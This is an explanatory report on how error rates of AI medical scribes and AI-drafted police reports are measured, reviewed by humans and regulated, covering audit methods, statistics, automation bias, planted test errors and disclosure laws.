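One error fit none of the researchers' categories, which they had based on earlier studies. A doctor suggested a thumb spica, a type of splint, and immediately withdrew the suggestion: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm." One scribe wrote "Thumb spica applied", and a second product made the same mistake. Both recorded a treatment that the doctor had mentioned but the patient never received.

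Fox and colleagues present this as a new type of failure, but their evidence is thin, amounting to about two separate errors in one consultation. The problem also isn't entirely new, since Kuhn's review of scribes describes drafts that keep a patient's first answer about a dose after the patient has corrected it. The Fox example is still useful to testers, because a script can easily include a doctor who changes their mind.

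A more common error was to describe a plan as already carried out. One note recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet booked it. Another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them.

### How the standard changes the result

Fox and colleagues then took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 proposed errors, and compared four ways of reviewing them.

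| Reviewer and instruction | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, strict, with GPT-5.4 deciding disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The strict instruction was to reject a proposed error if it was at all defensible, clinically unimportant or uncertain. The lenient one was to accept a proposed error if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even over something minor or arguable. Changing only this instruction raised the share of proposed errors that Claude Opus 5 accepted from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, although the scribes' notes were unchanged.

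Much of this gap comes from different standards for what counts as an error, rather than disagreement about facts. The strict panel accepted 4% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, and the lenient reviewer accepted 89%. Both can be right, since a misplaced sentence is worth moving but seldom harms anyone. Someone judging whether a scribe is dangerous needs something close to the strict figure, while someone estimating how much editing doctors will have to do needs the lenient one.

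The difference between the two strict reviewers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, is harder to explain. Both had the same instruction and evidence, but GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes. A published instruction is therefore not enough to make two audits comparable if different models carry them out.

Error rates also depend on whether the check allows inference. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, used an AI model to check notes generated from 100 consultations. When the model flagged everything that nobody had explicitly said, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it could accept reasonable medical inferences and consult reference data on diseases and drugs, the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators found a similar rate, 10.4%, though they may not have flagged the same statements as the model.

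The researchers, who work for a company that makes clinical documentation software, are right that a literal standard is too harsh. It can penalise a note for giving a drug's generic name when the patient used the brand name. But their looser standard also accepts a diagnosis the doctor never stated if the symptoms make it reasonable, even though the doctor may have had a different one in mind. Under that standard, the prostate diagnosis that scribes invented in the Bristol tests might count as correct. Evaluators should accept synonyms but count unstated diagnoses separately.

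The choice of method also helps to explain why omissions made up more than two thirds of the errors in scripted tests but only 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' audit. The strict panel accepted 24.6% of proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of proposed omissions, because a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact didn't need to be there. The panel also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, perhaps where a doctor wouldn't look for it.

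Yet only 28% of the errors counted by the lenient reviewer were omissions, so strictness can't be the whole explanation. Only one of the eleven targeted passes looked for omissions, while most of the others looked for errors in the text itself. Researchers who start from a checklist of facts that should be in the note are instead biased towards finding omissions. The audit is therefore weak evidence against the finding that omissions are the most common error.

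### The Ontario audit

The Ontario audit is more limited because the auditor did not test any scribes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario examined how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had chosen 20 approved products. Vendors had made notes from the two simulated recordings without being observed, and medical professionals at two health organisations had assessed those notes. The auditor took the error counts from the professionals' comments.

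All 20 approved products made at least one kind of error. Some of the invented material was about treatment, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. The counts could be too low, because a marker awarding points may not record every mistake.

The approved vendors scored an average of 12 out of 20 points for accuracy, in an evaluation worth 530 points. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth up to 159 points. The auditor recommended giving accuracy, security and bias controls more weight and setting a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario agreed to the minimum scores but rejected the extra weight.

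Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, said the errors arose during the province's review of the scribes, not in use with doctors. He also said that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). These notes harmed no patient, but Supply Ontario approved the products after seeing the errors, and its approval let doctors buy them. The minister's reply would be stronger if someone had retested the scribes before clinics started using them.

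The auditor's figures also show how easily one set of results can produce several error rates. A chart lists six of 20 products as having "incomplete information", but according to the text, 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health. The six products failed on both recordings, and the 17 failed on at least one. If the other 11 failed on one recording each, then 23 of the 40 notes were incomplete. The error rate could therefore be reported as 30% of products, 85% of products or 58% of notes.

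### Units of failure

Suppose a scribe writes 100 notes, each containing 40 statements. Checkers find 60 false statements, spread over 35 of the notes.

| Unit | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 60 ÷ (100 × 40) | 1.5% |
| Errors per note | 60 ÷ 100 | 0.6 |
| Notes with at least one error | 35 ÷ 100 | 35% |

A vendor could advertise 98.5% accuracy while a critic says a third of the same tool's notes contain errors, and both could be right. Doctors probably care most about the share of notes with errors, because they sign whole notes. The number of errors per note is a better measure of how much there is to fix.

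Anyone who knows the length of the notes can convert an error rate of 1.5% of statements into 0.6 errors per note. Calculating the share of notes with an error also requires knowing how the errors cluster, because 60 errors could all be in two notes or be spread across 60. If each statement had an independent 1.5% chance of being false, about 45% of notes would contain an error. In the example only 35% do, because the notes with errors average 1.7 errors each.

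Real errors also cluster in a minority of notes. Fox and colleagues' 618 findings average 1.09 per note, but more than two thirds of the notes had none and one had 18.

Researchers need a different denominator for omissions, such as the number of facts on a checklist or sentences in the transcript, because a missing fact isn't one of the statements in the note. If they added omissions to false statements and divided by the length of the note, a scribe would look better simply for writing more.

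*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure appears to come from a study, also cited by Fox and colleagues, in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. It is the share of sentences that contained a hallucination. If each note had 40 sentences and the errors were scattered at random, about 45% of notes would contain at least one. Some of the variation in published rates may therefore come from studies using different units, such as sentences or whole notes.

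### How many clean tests support a low failure rate

A tester may find no errors at all and still know little about the tool. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the tester runs n independent trials. The chance that every trial is clean is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and it takes about 300 to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. For an error that might kill someone, a hospital may want a rate below one in 1,000, and supporting that claim would take about 3,000 clean trials.

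The shortcut is unreliable with very few trials, but the exact formula still works. A product that handled both of Ontario's recordings perfectly could have a true failure rate as high as 78%. Similarly, the independent clinician's 12 out of 12 in the scribe audit is compatible with about a fifth of the published errors being false alarms.

Even a good tool can easily fail this test. A scribe that fails once in 200 notes has half the failure rate that a 1% target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 notes without a failure. After one failure, the tester can still support a rate below 1% by extending the test to about 470 trials with no further failures, provided they planned for this before they started.

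The trials must also be independent. Running one consultation 300 times does not produce 300 independent trials, and neither does collecting 300 notes from one doctor who speaks unclearly. Fox and colleagues therefore calculated their margin of error by resampling whole consultations rather than single notes.

Comparing two products also takes many notes. In the sample of 115 notes, the failure rate was 27.8%, with a 95% interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. The researchers warn that a test of this size won't distinguish products whose rates are ten percentage points apart. A larger test need not cost much, since model calls for the whole audit came to about $530. Most of the time went on capturing the notes, because a scribe that works from live audio needs each consultation played at normal speed.

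### How far to trust the judges

Two reviewers can agree most of the time and still have quite different standards. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 agreed on 86.2% of the errors proposed in the scribe audit, which sounds high. But one rejected 90.6% of them and the other 81.3%, so they would have agreed on about 75% even if each had chosen at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

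(86.2 − 75.4) ÷ (100 − 75.4) = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.44 is moderate.

Clinicians may do no better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a similar scale. They also cite a vendor's test in which unaided clinicians flagged errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the software raised many false alarms, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

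Scores for overall quality are also unreliable. Many researchers use the PDQI-9, a questionnaire on which raters score a note for qualities such as accuracy and organisation. Fox and colleagues found that when raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice, their scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Suki's *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* reports that raters using the questionnaire on 84 pairs of notes could not agree on what counted as a hallucination. Suki sells a scribe and has an interest in how people judge such products, but its finding is consistent with the independent evidence. The Australian and American comparisons of scribes with doctors also relied on quality scores, which is another reason not to read much into small differences there.

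*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the audit, found that AI judges were much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts. The study tested whether judges would give a flawed note a lower score than an otherwise identical sound one, using 495 pairs made by removing, adding or altering a fact. Guessing would be right half the time, for a score of 0.50. Eight designs of judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

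Omissions are harder for the judge to detect than false statements because they leave nothing in the note to check against the transcript. The researchers got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The best version still missed most notes with an omission, catching 36.9% of them, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. A hospital that relies on an ordinary AI judge could conclude that its scribe rarely leaves anything out when the judge is failing to detect the omissions.

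Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so they are an imperfect standard for judging a tool's draft. Fox and colleagues used an AI model to compare 98 reference notes from two public collections with their transcripts, and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A scribe that correctly recorded something the doctor had left out would score lower when compared with such a note.

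A judge may also favour fluent writing, or text like its own. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had five AI models judge summaries written by people and by the models themselves, and discarded each model's verdict on its own work. Both the models and human raters preferred the human summaries overall, mainly because these were more informative and faithful to the source, though the human raters found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent.

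Severity ratings depend heavily on the rater. When two AI models graded the importance of the same details in the companion paper, their agreement (kappa) was 0.18. With written definitions of each grade, it was 0.66, but the models and the details had also changed, so the definitions may not explain all of the increase. The two clinicians in the scribe audit used written definitions and never differed from the AI grade by more than one level. But the doctor who co-wrote the paper graded four of 20 errors as more serious than the AI had, and the independent clinician graded three of 12 as less serious.

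The auditors twice discarded unimportant errors, and the AI grader rated 77% of the remaining errors as critical. In the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, British GPs rated most of the errors they had seen in AI notes as insignificant to moderate. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the audit's figure excludes the unimportant errors and the GPs may not have noticed some of the worst ones.

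### What a published failure rate should report

NHS England's guidance requires health organisations to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions before they adopt a scribe, but Fox and colleagues point out that the guidance sets no standard for calculating that rate. Researchers haven't agreed on a standard either. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of studies evaluating such tools, found that none used an established, published framework.

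A supplier could therefore meet the requirement with almost any number. One vendor's published figure was that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted missing information as a defect only if the gap was major or critical. For a reader to compare one rate with another, the publisher needs to state at least the following:

- the product, its settings and the date of the test, since vendors update their software constantly;
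- where the input came from, how many separate encounters it covered, and whether the tool also had a patient record or other data;
- whether the errors were in the raw draft or in the version a person had edited;
- the number of errors, the number of drafts with at least one, and the length of the drafts, so that readers can work out more than one kind of rate;
- the exact instructions to the reviewers, including how they treated inferences, minor errors and facts recorded in the wrong place;
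- how the reviewers searched for errors, how often they agreed, and how many planted errors they found, with omissions counted separately;
- a margin of error that allows for several drafts coming from the same encounter.

The same reviewers should also check records that people wrote without the tool. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's evaluation in which raters found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of the notes doctors wrote for the same visits. Without the second figure, the AI scribe would look far worse.

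A police department could publish a useful error rate in a few sentences, as in this example with invented numbers: "We chose 300 Draft One drafts at random, each from a different call in March. Before officers edited them, 24 drafts (8%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 12%) misstated who had done or said something. Two reviewers checked every draft against the full recording, and they found 18 of the 20 errors we had planted in other drafts." The department would first have to set Draft One to keep its original drafts.

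## Whether human review and other safeguards catch the errors

Most published error rates for AI medical scribes describe uncorrected drafts. Vendors and police departments reply that a person checks every draft before it becomes a record. Axon's president, Josh Isner, told CNN that the report has to be the officer's own and that the officer has to sign off on what happened (Duffy and Williams, *How AI is being used in police stations to help draft reports*, 2025). That check protects people only if the officer notices the false sentence, and people are worse at noticing mistakes when a machine that is usually right has written the draft.

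### Automation bias

People tend to accept an automated aid's output and overlook what it fails to report, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and gauges, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding.

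The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students without an aid responded to 97% of those six, but students with one responded to only 59%. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed about four of them on average, although their own instruments contradicted it. They knew that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. They even underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" is therefore unlikely to be enough.

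Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the other students on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 that it got wrong. A drafting tool could likewise improve the average report while making officers worse at catching the tool's mistakes.

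The comparison with report writing is inexact because the students had to keep steering while they watched the gauges, whereas an officer can stop to reread a paragraph and remembers some of the call.

Professionals show the same bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

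Police departments rely heavily on the officer's signature to prevent this. Research on pilots gives some reason to doubt that it works. In the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that making pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights did not significantly affect how they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. An officer at the end of a long shift may sign a report, and so be responsible for it, without feeling responsible.

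A second reviewer may catch few additional errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had missed, and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing events the automation had missed. If that carries over to drafting, training could help officers question false sentences in a draft but not notice what it leaves out.

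### How many errors reviewers catch

In a test by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors reviewing text with planted errors caught only about a quarter to a third of them. They missed omissions about as often as false details. The task differed from checking a scribe's note, but other reviewers did only somewhat better. Clinicians who had the source document beside an AI summary found 50.4% of its omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words, an easier task, found 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%.

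Even when an AI tool makes few errors, doctors who miss most of them can end up signing faulty notes often. Taylor and colleagues (2026) found significant errors in 19 of 356 AI-written clinical notes, or 5.3%. If doctors caught a third of such errors, and each faulty note had one, about 3.6% of signed notes would still contain an error. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would sign a faulty one roughly every day and a half.

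Supervisors could reduce the number of errors in police reports, but how much depends on whether they notice errors the officer missed. If the officer and supervisor each caught a third of the errors independently, 44% would remain, compared with 67% if the supervisor noticed only those the officer had already corrected. A supervisor who wasn't at the scene and doesn't watch the footage has only the text to go on, and the supervisors in the blind study could not tell which reports had involved AI.

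How much people edit is a poor guide to how carefully they check. In Taylor and colleagues' data, doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. A doctor may leave a note untouched because it needed no changes, or edit it heavily mostly to tidy it. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often correct names, doses and details of tests, but also turn paragraphs into lists and move text between headings.

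*For the record* reports a much more favourable result for human review, which cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors may have been easier to spot than a language model's. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, like the "bank pen" in Arvada, whereas a language model tends to write sentences that make sense even when they are wrong.

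*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal uses of AI, argues that a reviewer can find what a document leaves out only by redoing the work. This claim is too strong when the reviewer was present, since an officer may remember that the suspect had a limp and notice that the report doesn't mention it. It is about right for a supervisor who wasn't there, and it becomes more accurate for the officer as the memory fades.

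Checking the source seems to matter more than reading closely. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, because the researchers could control how often it consulted the source. It caught none of the planted errors when it could look nothing up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. When told that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true figure was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Human reviewers may behave differently, but they also cannot tell from a fluent sentence alone whether it matches the source.

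The police lawyer Eric Atstupenas expects officers to relax in a similar way. According to Police1, he told police chiefs that an officer may check early drafts against notes and recordings, find dozens of them accurate, and eventually stop reading closely enough to notice an invented fact. As a tool improves, officers could therefore miss a larger share of its remaining errors. Whether signed reports become more accurate depends on whether the number of errors falls faster than officers' attention does.

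Reading an inaccurate draft can also alter the memory an officer would use to check it. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, the same team says that errors in such reports can distort people's memory of an incident. Actively reviewing the report gave only partial protection.

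An officer who attended an incident should remember it better than the participants, who had read about theirs. But FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that officers often testify months or years later and typically rely on their reports for the details.

### What finding a planted absurdity proves

Axon plants obvious errors in Draft One's drafts to deter careless reviewing. WXYZ, a Detroit television station, watched police in Warren, Michigan, demonstrate the tool, which wrote that a convincing alibi involving a time loop had cleared the main suspect. Another planted error involves trained squirrels. Officers have to find and delete these sentences, which some call "Easter eggs". Ann O'Brien, a Phoenix councilwoman who pushed for that city's pilot, told ABC15 that the planted error stops officers from just ticking a box.

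An officer who deletes the planted sentence about a time loop has read and understood it, but didn't need the recording or any memory of the call to know it was false. The officer would need one or the other to notice that the draft has Mark holding the knife when the witness meant Dean. The planted sentence therefore tests for the kind of mistake people already catch, such as a draft saying that a colleague turned into a frog.

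Finding an absurd planted sentence is only weak evidence that an officer reads closely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of officers read closely and half skim, and that close readers find the absurd sentence 99% of the time and skimmers 90%. The probability that an officer who finds it is a close reader is then 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90), or 52%, up from 50% before the test. If the planted error is instead a plausible one, such as a remark attributed to the wrong brother, and close readers find it 60% of the time and skimmers 10%, finding it raises the probability to 86%.

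If the software won't release a report until the officer finds the planted sentence, as in Phoenix, every submitted report has passed, so passing doesn't show how carefully a particular officer read it. The check may still be useful because it forces officers to look at the text. But an officer who has seen a few planted sentences may skim for the silly one, delete it and feel that the checking is done.

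Planting plausible errors would be more informative but riskier, because an officer who missed one would sign a false statement. The software would have to remove any planted errors the officer missed and point them out. A department could then estimate how many real errors officers miss. Suppose officers find 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%, and correct 90 real ones in the same reports. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the drafts contained about 150 real errors, and about 60 remain in the signed reports.

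Warren also requires officers to write at least 10% of each narrative. This makes it harder to submit a raw draft, but an officer can meet the requirement by adding a paragraph about the scene without checking the other 90%. EFF found, in emails from Axon to the police in Frederick, Colorado, that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

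### Technical safeguards and their measured effect

Software can also point to the sentences that most need checking. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a system that marks statements in a medical summary that the source doesn't seem to support, and source sentences that the summary seems to have wrongly left out. It flagged 88% of the sentences that clinicians had identified as hallucinated.

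In a preliminary test of 75 reviews, the share of omissions identified by either the clinician or the system rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, with no increase in review time. But the share that clinicians themselves detected rose only to 60.3%. Clinicians apparently did not act on many of the omissions the software flagged, much as the pilots and students overlooked what was on their instruments, so the 60.3% figure is the better guide to how many omissions would be corrected in the record.

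The system also highlighted 26% to 29% of the source as possible omissions for short documents such as radiology reports, and 62% to 72% for three collections of longer documents. Highlighting is little help to someone who still has to reread two thirds of a file.

Ranking the possible omissions and showing only the first few is more practical. *OmitEHR* (2026) listed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 hospital summaries. Two clinicians agreed that 28.4% of these were meaningful, and 56.4% were meaningful according to at least one of them. All but one of the lists contained at least one omission that both considered meaningful. A doctor could read ten lines in about a minute, which seems worthwhile for finding about three important facts.

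A system that flags omissions well in a test may perform differently on a product's notes. One of Fox and colleagues' fact-listing systems flagged 24.6% of notes in which the researchers had created an omission and only 2.7% of complete notes. On notes written by commercial scribes, it flagged 51.7% of those with a known omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the earlier audit had found no errors. A hospital that relied on the first test would therefore get about eight times as many apparent false alarms as it expected. Some of these flags were probably right, since the audit was strict and may have missed omissions.

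Quoting unclear speech avoids a wrong paraphrase but preserves any mishearing. In *Beyond WER*, requiring supporting quotations reduced the number of unsafe records, but most records were still unsafe when there was loud background talk.

Linking each sentence to the matching few seconds of the recording would make checking quicker. No published test appears to measure how many more errors reviewers catch with such links. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the best indirect evidence, an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. An officer is probably more likely to check a sentence if it takes one click than if it means searching through 40 minutes of video. Links cannot help reviewers find omissions, because omitted events have no sentence to link from.

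When the recording is ambiguous, the natural remedy is to ask the officer. A question such as "Who pulled the knife, Mark or Dean?" takes a few seconds to answer on the day of the call. But the tool has to recognise the ambiguity and ask, and the general-purpose models that Su and Cardie tested rarely did. The wording also matters, since a tired officer may just say yes to "Did Mark pull the knife?" No published trial appears to show how many false statements such questions prevent in police reports.

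The most promising safeguard may be to have the officer dictate a short account of what happened before seeing the draft, and to have the department keep that account. Spearing and colleagues' work suggests that the order matters, because reading the draft first could influence the officer's memory. Software could then list the differences between the account and the draft, so that the officer would resolve specific discrepancies rather than simply approve a smooth narrative. The comparison would also show where the draft left out a fact that the officer had mentioned.

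This step also seems untested with officers drafting reports, and it would take a few minutes per report. Draft One saved no significant time in the Manchester trial, so many departments may not want to add the step. A department could limit it to reports on arrests and violent incidents, where a false sentence does the most damage.

### Why the first draft matters

A reader who finds a false sentence in an officer's submitted report needs to know whether the officer or the software wrote it. An EFF investigation published in July 2025 found that readers usually could not tell with Draft One, because the software's draft disappeared when the officer closed the window.

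Axon chose this deliberately. In a recorded discussion, a product manager said the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". Another Axon employee compared the draft to the earlier versions of a document an officer types in a word processor, which nobody has to keep. EFF replies that a word processor doesn't supply the sentences. EFF has the better argument, because an AI draft is a separate account, made from evidence, that may have influenced the officer's, whereas an officer's abandoned wording shows only how the officer's own account developed.

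Axon promoted its audit logs as a form of transparency, but EFF found that they recorded little more than who had requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings. Departments could not export a list of reports drafted with the tool, and police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't produce one. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "Draft One". Axon itself tracked which reports were drafted with the tool, and exported the data for Frederick's police when they needed it.

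Departments can now choose to keep the original draft. Comparing it with the signed report would show which errors officers correct, and whether some officers never correct any. Atstupenas notes that differences between the two could be especially important if the draft contains something favourable to the accused. For example, a defence lawyer will want to know why a signed report leaves out a draft's statement that a witness was unsure.

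A reviewer can't tell from the draft alone whether a sentence is true. In the Australian test, only the footage exposed the false threat. A department that wants to measure errors has to keep the recording, the transcript and any notes the officer gave the tool, as well as the draft.

### Laws, prosecutors and courts

Authorities have responded in very different ways. The table gives the position in autumn 2026, mostly from Police1's October account.

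| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Reports must name the AI program and carry the officer's signed verification. Agencies must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as the report. | Law since 1 January 2026 |
| Utah | Agencies must have an AI policy. Records must disclose AI use, and the author must certify having reviewed them for accuracy. | Law |
| King County, Washington | Prosecutors refuse narratives produced with AI assistance. | Policy since September 2024, still in place |
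| Connecticut | Prosecutors have suspended the use of AI programs to write criminal reports. | Statewide moratorium, confirmed in 2026 |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | One court commissioner has questioned AI-assisted narratives in two cases. | No general rule |

California's law, which began as SB 524, goes furthest towards making errors traceable. Ferguson writes in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice* that the audit trail must identify who used the AI and which recordings it worked from. The law also says that an AI draft is not the officer's official statement, which should make it harder for a lawyer to treat a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer said. EFF wrote in 2025 that Draft One couldn't comply with the bill because it didn't keep drafts. The option to keep them removes that objection if departments use it.

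Utah's rules require a report to disclose that AI was involved and its author to vouch for it, but Police1 lists no duty to keep the draft. Disclosure is still useful because a defence lawyer may not know to ask without it. Ferguson reports that police in Lafayette and Fort Collins had deliberately switched off Draft One's default disclosures, so leaving disclosure to departments is unreliable. Neither state's rules, as Police1 and Ferguson describe them, require anyone to compare a sample of reports with the recordings. Ferguson puts the share of criminal cases that end in plea bargains at more than 95%, so many retained drafts will probably go unread.

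King County's prosecutors refused AI-assisted reports because they feared that officers would overlook errors during review. Refusal avoids that risk but gives up any benefit the tools bring, and it depends on officers admitting that they used one. Other prosecutors are less strict. WXYZ reported in September that those in Macomb County, Michigan, want police to consult them first, and that they recommend safeguards including obvious planted errors. The prosecutor in neighbouring Wayne County was still writing a policy. The undersheriff of Kent County, also in Michigan, said that prosecutors there liked the AI-assisted reports because they were more thorough.

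Commissioner Daniel Fenzel made both Maricopa County rulings, but they differ. In the drink-driving case, according to ABC15, he could not find probable cause because the account behind the Truleo report was missing, although the trooper had reported a speed of over 100 mph, a smell of alcohol and open containers. Prosecutors still charged the driver later, according to Hindustan Times.

In the Gilbert case, Fenzel rejected the felony charge on other grounds. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence "limited" weight because the report disclosed little about the AI's contribution. Gilbert police say they know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised such concerns. Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, had earlier questioned immigration agents' credibility after learning that at least one had used ChatGPT for a use-of-force report, but that case set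 no binding rule on police reports either.

A representative of Arizona's state police told Pereira and Watts that the agency already requires troopers to check each AI draft against body-camera footage and a supervisor to review the report. Fenzel could not tell from the paperwork whether the trooper in the drink-driving case had done this check. Keeping the trooper's original account and attaching it to the report would have answered the objection.

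The county's prosecutors have instead drafted a longer disclosure for officers. ABC15 reports that in it, the officer states that AI served only as a writing aid and that the officer provided all the facts. Officers who use Draft One generally couldn't sign that truthfully, because the software takes facts from the body camera's audio, though officers who dictate an account to Truleo might be able to.
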